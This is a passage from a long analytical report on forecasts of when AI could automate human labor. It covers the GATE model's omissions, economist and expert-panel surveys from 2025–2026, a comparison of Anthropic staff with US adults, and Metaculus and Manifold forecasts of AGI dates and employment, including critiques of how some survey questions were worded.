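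The end point, the amount of computation needed for full automation, comes from comparisons with biology, not from observations of AI systems. Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations in the first 30 years of life. The largest training run of early 2025 had already used 50 times as many, and the default end point is about three trillion times as many. If Cotra's estimate were the end point, full automation would need no more computation than laboratories already have, whereas the default would require more than they can buy for decades.

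Even the present share of automated work is uncertain. Epoch AI's *GATE* starts at 10% and Korinek and Suh at 61%. They differ partly because Korinek and Suh count everything that capital does, including ordinary machinery, while Epoch AI's figure reflects the small share of the economy that goes to computing. Epoch AI also cites the 10% fall in labor demand that Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed to changes in tasks between 1987 and 2017. But that is a net change over 30 years, so it is weak evidence for how much work machines could do in 2017.

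### What the GATE model leaves out

Epoch AI's model does not include the creation of new tasks. *GATE* acknowledges that some commentators expect new work to prevent full automation, but leaves that possibility out because it would make the calculations much harder. Users can make the simulated investors unsure whether AI will ever be able to do every task, which delays investment, but the rule that governs automation in the simulation still ends with 100% of tasks automated. No setting tests whether full automation will happen, so the model can only help estimate when it would.

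GATE also leaves out the difficulty of automating physical work, a serious omission in a forecast about all occupations. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says the model assumes that AI without a body can perfectly replace human labor in every task, although in practice it would often need equipment such as robots. The model therefore treats the work of surgeons and electricians as automatable as soon as a large enough AI system exists. It allows no time to develop robots or make them cheaper than workers. This makes its dates too early for full automation of labor, and closer to forecasts for non-physical work.

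Two further omissions could make the dates too early. The model does not limit the supply of training data, which may be especially expensive to collect for physical work. It also places no limit on how much computation can go into one training run, although delays in moving data between chips could severely limit runs larger than about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Even if algorithms reached their default ceiling and extra computation during use gave the maximum help, reaching the default end point would take a run of about 10³⁰ actual operations, which is within that range.

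Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* acknowledges that the default results for the near future are implausible, and calls the forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The simulated planner immediately spends 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on AI development because it knows exactly how much computation full automation needs and how large the economic return will be. No real government or company would risk investing on that scale.

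Three optional settings reduce this problem, though Epoch AI leaves them off by default. One makes investors uncertain about how far automation can go. Another reduces spending on research, because companies cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The last prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks, so the work that machines cannot yet do limits growth more tightly. All three tend to slow the feedback from automation to investment and so delay the end date.

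Such adjustments make the model more realistic but harder to use. It has more than forty parameters, and the optional settings can make the simulation especially unstable, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. A user who wants the model to forecast full automation in a particular decade can probably find reasonable-looking settings that produce that result.

### The modelers' own expectations

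People who build these models do not necessarily believe the default results. Ege Erdil, who worked on Epoch AI's model, said in 2025 that he expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045. Extending the trends to the default end point gives an earlier date, 2038. Erdil's forecast excludes physical work, so his date for all occupations should be later than 2045.

*How close is AI to taking my job*, by another member of the Epoch AI team, approached the question through the tasks of a single job. One task was to reproduce the GATE model's interactive website well enough for practical use. It warned that the forecasts for these tasks did not imply losing the job by early 2029.

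## Economists and expert panels, 2025 and 2026

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026 by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues, asked people separately about how fast AI will improve and how the economy will respond. Respondents gave the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also forecast economic growth, labor force participation and other measures for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming each level of progress had occurred (conditional forecasts).

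The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, while AI Impacts' 2016 survey took researchers about 12 minutes. Experts earned $100 an hour.

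Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for a survey that took a working day, and 147 of them, or about 3%, finished it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group invited for being well known, such as Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents, which made the long-range forecasts of labor force participation somewhat more extreme.

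### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not employers use it. An AI system counts as capable of a task only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, with human assistants | Cuts years of research to months or days |
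| Freelance software jobs | Does half of those that take a person a day | Does almost all of those that take up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Writing | Decent short stories | Novels that need normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
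| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. The economists gave it 14% on average, but a quarter of them gave it 6.7% or less and another quarter gave it at least 20%.

Even the rapid scenario falls short of full automation of labor. In it, AI surpasses people at most, but not all, cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of customer service agents, paralegals and clerks. The scenario does not mention surgeons or nurses. The chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2030 must therefore be lower than the 14% given for this scenario.

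### Participation falls to 55%, not to zero

In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. All four groups expect this share to fall by 2050, and to fall further if AI progress is rapid.

| Median forecast of participation in 2050 | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% |
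| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists were unsure about the rapid case, with an 80% interval for 2050 of 45.5% to 61%, according to the organizers' summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The summary gives the US Congressional Budget Office's projection for 2050 as about 62.2%, which is higher than even the economists' forecast without rapid progress.

AI accounts for about half of the fall to 55%, and an aging population and other trends account for the rest. Karger and colleagues calculated this by comparing scenarios. From 62% in February 2026, labor force participation drops 7 points by 2050 in the rapid scenario and 2.8 points in the slow one. The 4.2-point difference is 60% of the larger drop. Among about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that is 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million.

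This calculation assumes that AI has almost no effect on participation in the slow scenario. But the scenarios describe AI only in 2030, and it could improve a great deal over the following 20 years. One economist in the survey expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whichever scenario held in 2030. If so, the 4.2 points measure the effect of getting advanced AI early, and AI's full effect on participation in 2050 would be larger.

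In the rapid scenario, the economists forecast 55% participation and 6% unemployment in 2050, so roughly 52% of adults would still have jobs, compared with about 60% in early 2025. In their combined forecasts, there is a 14% chance that participation will be below 45% if progress is rapid. They also give rapid progress a 14% chance, so the chance of both is about 2%.

The economists expected people to change occupations more than to stop working. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that care and service jobs would grow from 46% of the labor force to 57% by 2050, while industrial and skilled manual jobs would shrink from 13% to 8%. They expected white-collar jobs to stay at about a fifth, although superforecasters expected a fall to 16%. The decline in manual work fits a scenario in which factory robots can do any task, though many discussions of AI assume that office work will go first.

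The income forecasts also show that these economists were not imagining full automation. They expected workers to receive 45% of economic output in 2050 if progress is rapid, down from 55% in 2025. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers' share can be as low as 9% once machines can do everything. The economists forecast annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s and the AI experts forecast 5.3%, while the model's economy grows by 18% a year.

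Participation can also fall for reasons that have little to do with automation. The median economist in the survey thought that paying every adult $1,000 a month would lower participation in 2030 by two points. That is about the same as the forecast difference between the AI scenarios, in which participation that year is 2.2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress.

### Why the economists expected gradual change

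On average, the economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet their overall forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, hardly more than the recent rate. To explain this, they most often wrote that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity measurably. One economist noted that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electric power.

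Others wrote about shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build data centers and power plants. Some expected trade wars, lower immigration and an aging population to cancel out part of the gains from AI. When explaining their participation forecasts, respondents most often discussed jobs lost to AI, workers retraining or changing jobs, demographic change and the historical record. Those who expected the fastest growth put more weight on scientific breakthroughs.

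These arguments are mostly about how quickly AI will be adopted. If AI spread as slowly as electricity did in manufacturing, machines that could do most tasks in 2030 would still be replacing workers in 2080. A forecast of 55% labor force participation in 2050 therefore doesn't give a date for full automation, and neither do other employment forecasts.

Respondents may also have stayed too close to the past data that Karger and colleagues displayed prominently beside each question, as the researchers acknowledge. Past data are a reasonable starting point for forecasting the labor market, but no past economy had machines like those in the rapid scenario.

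### What they disagree about

Two economists can forecast different participation rates because they disagree about what AI will be like, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. In 2025 Cunningham argued that most of the dispute over AI's economic effects was about what AI will be like. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread.

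They first combined each economist's probability distributions into one pool. The total variance of the pool is then

total variance = variance within scenarios + variance between scenarios.

The variance between scenarios comes from the difference between the average outcome when AI progress is rapid and the average when it is not. This variance and the variance within scenarios each split into forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. The resulting four parts are shown here for the economists' participation forecasts.

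| Share of the total variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about participation in a given scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about participation in a given scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own stated uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement between them is about how a given level of AI progress would affect participation. On this evidence, their forecasts would be only slightly closer if they all agreed on the chance of rapid progress.

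The method can produce a different result. In a made-up example from Karger and colleagues, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and another gives it 10%. Both expect it to raise annual growth from 2% or a little more, the first to 8% and the second to 6%. The difference between scenarios then accounts for 89% of the variance.

For real participation forecasts, that part is small because the economists expected the scenarios to have similar outcomes. Their medians imply participation of about 58.8% in 2050 without rapid progress, or 3.8 points more than with it. If a rapid scenario has probability *p* and changes the average outcome by *g* points, the variance between scenarios is

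*p*(1 − *p*)*g*² = 0.14 × 0.86 × 3.8² ≈ 1.7.

The total variance is about 45, so this accounts for roughly 4% of it, close to the published figure.

How much this refutes Cunningham depends on the year. The scenarios fix the state of AI in 2030, so two economists who agree on the scenario may still expect very different AI in 2045. The calculation counts any resulting gap in their 2050 forecasts as disagreement about the economy. That may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios grows from 11.6% of the variance for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050, although people would probably also disagree more about the economy itself over a longer period.

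Even for 2030, the scenarios are ambiguous because they combine writing, programming and robotics. Someone who expects very good software but poor robots could choose the same scenario as someone who expects both to be good. Karger and colleagues recognize this problem but think it is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

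### A panel's date for artificial general intelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the economic survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people who work in AI companies and policy research, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists answer new questions every month, and the organizers repeat some questions to see whether panelists change their minds.

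The eighth round took place from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the two conditions that a commercially available AI system has to meet:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
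- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This standard requires high quality, since the system has to beat a very good accountant, but it is otherwise much easier to meet than full automation of labor. It excludes physical work and lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks. An AI accountant that cost four times as much as a human one could also qualify.

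Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then forecast when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a conditional date of 2050. If it did happen, the experts forecast a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a conditional date of 2047.

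The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast but omits the condition, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts expected. The 2050 date excludes the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100, just as Gruetzemacher and colleagues' dates excluded the people who answered "never".

The chance that the event happens by a given year is the chance that it happens at all, multiplied by the chance that it comes by that year if it does:

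P(by year *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by year *t*, if before 2100).

For 2050, this is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the experts' answers imply a 40% chance by then.

| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' unconditional chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the 50% expected by 2050 and the 75% expected by 2065. If the curve rises in a straight line between those years, that happens in 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, multiplying by 0.8 gives an unconditional 40% chance by 2047. Their 50% date would be about 2054 or 2055 if their curve rose as fast as the experts' after that.

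Published medians allow only a rough conversion, because the panelist who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inés | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Tomas | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Mei | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 25%. The error would disappear if the panelists who were most confident that AGI would come also expected it soonest. That is plausible for many of them, but confirming it would require the individual answers. The late 2050s is therefore an estimate of the panel's view, accurate to within perhaps a decade.

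The date also depends on when experts will agree that a system meets the definition, which may differ from when one first does. Some panelists might dispute for years whether AI had mastered the last few occupations, while others might declare success early, after an impressive product launch. Since the definition excludes physical work, the panel's date for all occupations would presumably be later.

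Opinion within the panel has moved toward a larger role for AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale places electricity, a technology of the century, at 8 and agriculture, a technology of the millennium, at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Since these are the same people, a change in who took part cannot explain the increases, as it might between two rounds of the AI Impacts survey. But most people changed their rating by less than a point, and the ratings don't measure when AI will automate all occupations.

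### A question about votes, reported as a probability

The scenarios in the economic survey came from LEAP's first round in 2025. The institute reported that the average expert in that round saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, not how probable each scenario was.

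A share of votes and a probability are different quantities. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of victory. Likewise, a panelist who expected 30% of colleagues to choose "slow" would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that prediction. The report presented that answer as a 30% chance of slow progress.

The blogger titotal took up the criticism with the organizers. He distinguished three questions: (1) how likely rapid progress is, (2) how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" as its most common answer, and (3) what share of the panel will choose it. The institute had asked the third question, described it in a footnote as something close to the second, and reported the answers as if they concerned the first. Titotal argued that if the organizers confused the questions, respondents probably did too. At least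 one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The organizers defended the question itself because they can check in 2030 how the panel votes and reward accurate forecasts, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. They also said the mistake did not affect the report's main findings. titotal largely accepted these points but suggested also asking directly for the probability of rapid progress. That question would be easy to add, and readers would know what the experts believed without having to guess what they thought of one another.

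In the March 2026 study, Karger and colleagues used the same three scenarios but worded the question differently, asking for the probability that each scenario would be the one an expert panel selected most often at the end of 2030. The economists' 14% is therefore a probability, so the objection about vote shares does not apply to it.

It is still a probability of what a panel will say, and that can differ from the probability of what AI will do. Take an economist who believes there is a 5% chance of rapid progress, and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of judging wrongly in either case. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

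0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

This economist would answer 14% while thinking rapid progress much less likely. Economists who trusted the panel completely would give the same answer to both questions. The survey included no question about trust in the panel, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The later study also showed respondents a forecast from the first panel before they answered. In June 2025, experts had expected about 30% of panelists to choose slow progress, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. These expected vote shares appeared next to a question about probabilities. The economists' average of 47% for the moderate scenario was very close to the 48% they had just read, though this could be a coincidence. Their averages for the other two scenarios clearly differed from the figures shown.

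Bouchard had also objected that even the slow scenario was too ambitious, and that offering nothing slower would push respondents toward expecting fast progress. An author of the LEAP report replied that "best matching" allowed people who expected less to choose the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. The concern that the options steer respondents is reasonable, and only a second version of the question with a less ambitious lower end could settle it. But the complaint that the slow scenario is too ambitious now looks wrong for research, at least. In that scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways by 2030, but it was doing so regularly in mathematics by autumn 2026.

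### Anthropic's staff and American adults

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with adults in the United States. People who work at an AI company may know more than outsiders about what its systems can do, but they also have reasons to expect a lot from those systems. Anthropic published the study itself in October 2026. Its authors include Anton Korinek, who also co-wrote the scenarios in which wages collapse.

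A Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees, surveyed in August 2026. On average, employed US adults estimated that AI would be able to cover 28% of their own working time by 2030, while Anthropic's staff estimated 75%. Sacher and colleagues report that over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

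Part of this gap must come from differences between the two groups' jobs. Anthropic's employees work mostly at computers, while the American workforce includes roofers, nurses and cooks. A software engineer who says 80% and a roofer who says 10% might agree about what AI will be able to do. Comparing Anthropic's employees with programmers and managers at companies that do not develop AI would show how much of the gap remains among people who do similar work.

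Differences in experience probably matter too. According to the summary, the two groups described what AI can do now in similar terms. But 59% of Anthropic's staff said AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Staff may use better tools, or be better at choosing tasks for them. They may also be more enthusiastic when estimating the time saved.

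Anthropic's staff are also a self-selected group, like the attendees of the conference on artificial general intelligence in Müller and Bostrom's survey. People who expect AI to transform work are more likely to join a company that is trying to build such AI. Many employees of AI companies also own shares in them, and Anthropic, which published the results, sells AI. The staff may still be right, but their answers should be treated as the expectations of one company's employees, not as a forecast by AI experts in general.

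The two groups disagreed much less about how automation would affect employment. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was very similar among staff and the public. Sacher and colleagues conclude from this that the groups disagree more about AI's future abilities than about how those abilities would affect jobs.

This does not necessarily contradict the result for economists, whose disagreement was almost entirely about economic effects, because the two studies compare different people. Economists also disagreed about how fast AI would progress, but this made little difference to their forecasts because, on average, they expected fairly similar outcomes whether or not progress was rapid. Anthropic's staff and the public differ greatly about AI itself, with 91% of staff but only 39% of US adults expecting it to be able to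 make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Two groups that disagree this much about the technology can make very different forecasts even if they agree about economics.

People's forecasts of economic growth also do not necessarily match what their views about AI would imply. When the researchers entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median US adult's beliefs implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. When Karger and colleagues had asked the public directly a few months earlier, the public forecast average growth of only 2.4% a year up to 2030. Either people underestimate how much growth their own expectations about AI imply, or the model leaves out delays that they sensibly take into account.

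## Forecasting platforms and their questions about jobs

Forecasting platforms keep questions open for years and let people revise their answers whenever they learn something new, whereas a survey records only what people thought when they answered it. Metaculus, which anyone can join, has published forecasts of when AGI will arrive since 2020 and forecasts of American employment since April 2026. Manifold, a site where people trade on the answers, has a few small markets on AI taking most human jobs.

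Each question needs a verifiable outcome, a rule for checking it, and a date when the platform expects to have the answer. On Metaculus, forecasters give a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution for a date or a quantity. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* explains that the platform then takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is clear, Metaculus scores each forecaster. Forecasters don't stake money, but accurate ones rise on public leaderboards, and some tournaments have cash prizes.

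Manifold runs on play money called mana (Ṁ). A "yes" share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens, so a price of Ṁ0.30 implies a 30% chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% can expect to profit by buying, and enough such purchases raise the price to Ṁ0.40. The method depends on informed traders taking part.

### Why "all occupations" makes a poor question

According to *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a workable question must have an answer that people can verify, use data that will continue to be published in the same form, be hard to manipulate, and attract enough interest. A question about full automation of labor fails the first requirement because it concerns machines that could be built, even if nobody has built them, and no statistical agency publishes data on such machines. A referee would have to decide whether a robot surgeon that no hospital had bought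 would be cheaper than a human one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks about 830 occupations, and a dispute over any one of them could delay the answer.

Platforms therefore use substitutes. The employment level, the number of people with jobs, also changes with population and the business cycle. The labor force participation rate also falls when people retire. The employment-to-population ratio, the share of adults who have jobs, allows for population growth but not for aging or recessions. Questions about AGI depend on what machines can do, but they cover only a short list of abilities.

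will_aldred (2024), in *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?*, set one such question on Metaculus. In November 2025 the combined forecast of 106 people was 0.3%. For Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024), 32 forecasters gave 1%. These are easy to check but, like other employment forecasts, say little about capability. During the COVID-19 pandemic the ratio dropped to 51.3% without any advance in automation.

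### Metaculus' dates for AGI

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions. The easier one is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that passes a version of the Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation), does well on the math section of the SAT college entrance exam, and plays a difficult video game. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the system must also be able to explain how it works.

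The harder question has four conditions, and Manifold reproduces the wording of two of them. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a model Ferrari from written instructions, so the definition includes a very small amount of physical work.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
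|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2032 (August) | about 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | – |
| March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The 2022 drop took about a week. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, connects it with three advances: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and the Chinchilla paper, which showed how to train models more efficiently. But the post questions whether these were more important than earlier advances that had moved the date less. Many of the forecasters read the same website, LessWrong, where a prominent writer had just published a very pessimistic essay about AI. If forecasters were mainly reacting to each other's alarm, the new date reflected fewer independent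 judgments than the number of forecasters suggested.

The date had also been unstable before that. A commenter in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, a discussion from the same month, pointed out that the date had gone from 2032 to 2047 in just over a year. Another commenter warned that a system could meet the criteria without being able to automate all human work.

Leong (2023) recorded both dates in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* in March 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out. Leong noted that the dates are for a public announcement, so a qualifying system could exist earlier. Since then, the forecasts for the two questions have moved in opposite directions. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026 two years ago, and by late October 2026 it had moved to September 2027. The lower quartile,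 the date by which the crowd gives a 25% chance, was September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters had presumably not updated their answers, or thought that an existing system qualified but nobody had shown it yet.

In December 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was January 2032, with the middle half of the probability between 2027 and 2043. The forecast on Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* is now April 29, 2030, based on predictions from about 1,900 forecasters.

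In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours considers the definition both too strict and too loose. A system that could do every remote job might fail to meet it for lack of robotic skill. A system that met it might still be unable to do most remote jobs, because it couldn't carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. The expert panel's conditional date of 2050, by contrast, is for a system that can do nearly all non-physical work at a high professional standard.

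People who choose to answer Metaculus' AI questions also seem unusually interested in AI. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2048 under the same definition. They answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so timing explains some of the difference. But in 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030.

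### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus launched its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub in April 2026 with two philanthropic organizations. The Hub draws on a tournament of 93 questions about employment, pay, education and the wider economy, most of them for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Anyone can take part, and Metaculus pays five forecasters with strong records to answer and explain their reasoning. Metaculus uses official statistics to settle the questions about occupations.

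The table shows the forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) as of December 5, 2026. Employment figures are changes from 2025. The combined forecast gives a one-in-four chance that the result will be below the lower quartile and the same chance that it will be above the upper quartile. The last column shows the medians Metaculus published on June 5.

| | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Median in June |
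|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employment, 2027 | 46 | −2.3% | 0.0% | +1.8% | −0.8% |
| US employment, 2030 | 42 | −6.2% | −0.9% | +3.2% | −0.8% |
| US employment, 2035 | 61 | −11.3% | −2.2% | +4.5% | −2.0% |
| The same, if AI benchmarks stagnate | 48 | −5.2% | +0.7% | +6.0% | −0.2% |
| Software developers, 2035 | 61 | −31.8% | −10.4% | +4.9% | −8.1% |
| Registered nurses, 2035 | 56 | +1.4% | +11.8% | +28.7% | +10.6% |
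| Labor's share of national income, 2035 | 50 | 51.0% | 55.7% | 60.3% | 57.1% |

The median forecast for total employment in 2035 has changed little. It was about 3% below the 2025 level when Metaculus announced the Hub in April, 2.0% below in June and 2.2% below in December. The June and December medians were close even though the number of forecasters rose from 37 to 61 between those months.

Forecasts for particular occupations have changed much more. At launch, Metaculus reported that the three occupations with the worst prospects (software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives for services) would shrink by an average of 17.2% by 2035. In December, the median forecasts for the same three averaged a 9.6% decline. Forecasters had also expected growth for restaurant servers and schoolteachers, but now expect small declines for both. For software developers, the median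 moved by only two points between June and December, but the upper quartile fell from +25% to +5%, so forecasters now consider a boom in programming jobs less likely.

Forecasters expect shorter working weeks as well as fewer jobs. The median forecast for the average working week in 2035 is 36.5 hours, down from about 38. Together with the employment forecast, that implies roughly 6% fewer total hours of work. Some forecasters also expect "dark leisure", in which people who finish early with AI's help stay at work and do something else. This would not show up in official figures.

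### How much of the decline comes from AI

The employment question does not mention AI, so its answer also depends on everything else that could change the number of jobs. On the main question's page, Metaculus lists falling birth rates among the reasons to expect fewer jobs. The government projects job growth of about 3% over a decade, accounting for population aging but not for a large effect from AI. Metaculus treats the gap between this projection and the crowd's forecast as a sign that AI is the main cause.

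The question about stagnating benchmarks is a more direct test. It asks for employment in a world where AI stays at roughly its 2026 level, and the median answer is 2.9 points higher than the main forecast. This somewhat understates the effect of further progress, because the main forecast already includes some chance of stagnation. If that chance is *q*, the average forecasts should satisfy

overall = *q* × (stagnation) + (1 − *q*) × (continued progress).

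With *q* at 20%, employment would be about 3.0% lower in 2035 if progress continues, or 3.7 points below the stagnation case. This result is approximate because medians do not combine exactly this way.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Some people answered only one of the two questions, so Metaculus plans to repeat the comparison with its paid forecasters. A world where AI stagnates could also differ in other ways. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* lists a crash in technology shares as one factor, which would eliminate jobs and hide some of AI's effect. Forecasters there also expect existing models to become much cheaper and people to use them more effectively, so even the stagnation case includes some automation.

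### AGI in 2030 and almost full employment in 2035

The median forecasts on Metaculus are that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in April 2030 and that employment in 2035 will be only 2.2% lower than in 2025. For a third question, on the US employment-to-population ratio five years after AGI, 28 forecasters gave a median of 39.7%, with the middle half of the probability between 17.7% and 55.6%. The ratio was about 60% in early 2025, so the median would mean that about a third of jobs had gone, which makes the first two forecasts harder to accept together.

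A rough calculation shows the conflict. If AGI means the same event in both questions, it has a 50% chance of arriving by April 2030. In half of those cases, employment would be at least a third lower five years later. That makes about a 25% chance of losing at least a third of jobs by 2035. The Hub's forecast gives the same 25% chance to any fall greater than 11.3%. Both can be true only if almost every fall greater than 11.3% is a fall of at least a third. Population growth would make the loss of jobs slightly smaller than the fall in the ratio, but not nearly enough to explain the difference between the forecasts.

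The simplest explanation is that the views come from different people. About 1,900 people have given a date for general AI, 61 have forecast employment in 2035, and 28 have forecast employment after AGI. Someone who follows AI and thinks it will soon transform everything may never have opened the Hub. This would remove the contradiction, but there would then be no single Metaculus view of AI and jobs, and readers would have to decide which group to trust.

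Someone could also accept both main medians by concluding that "general AI" on Metaculus is not very general. A system that can converse for two hours and build a model car may be unable to run a project for a month or work safely on a building site. This explanation works only if useful work is considerably harder than the tests, as 80,000 Hours argues. If it is, the 2030 date is nearly useless as a forecast of full automation.

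Slow adoption would reconcile the dates even if AI became very capable. Patrick Molgaard, one of the paid forecasters, notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by 50%, although digital cameras had already made most of their work unnecessary. He expects new companies built around AI to need several years to displace older ones. But if AI could replace software developers in 2030 and their numbers fell as fast as those of photographic process workers, about half would be gone by 2035, while the Hub's median forecast is a loss of 10%. To match that forecast, adoption would have to be much slower than it was in photography, or begin later.

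Others expect people to stay necessary for parts of a job. One forecaster on the Hub cites the "O-ring" idea, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When one bad step can ruin a product, the steps people still do stay valuable after machines take over the rest. Cheaper services may also increase demand so much that firms hire more people. Both arguments hold only while machines do some necessary tasks worse than people, so they apply better to 2030 than to a world with full automation. The same forecaster expects them to weaken by 2035 and predicts mass unemployment, unless a backlash or a technical obstacle slows AI down.

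Ľuboš Saloky, another of the paid forecasters, expects employment to be about 11% lower in 2035 after counting people who give up looking for work, which is almost exactly the lower quartile of the combined forecast. The experts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* likewise expected large advances in AI and only small falls in participation by 2030, so the pattern is not unique to Metaculus. But the Hub's forecasts run five years further, so slow adoption would have to limit job losses for longer after AGI.

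The Hub's questions also require forecasters to assume that the world's population stays broadly stable, so the employment forecasts exclude the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe.

### Manifold's markets on half of all jobs

Manifold's *Will AI take 50% of human jobs before 2045?* resolves to "yes" if U-6, a broad measure of US unemployment, reaches 50%, or if labor force participation falls to 31.3%, half its 2024 level. U-6 includes some people who have stopped looking for work. Shorter hours do not count, and neither criterion requires showing that AI was the cause. Manifold's *In what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?* uses the same criteria, and its *In what year will AI take 90% of human jobs?* raises the thresholds to 90%.

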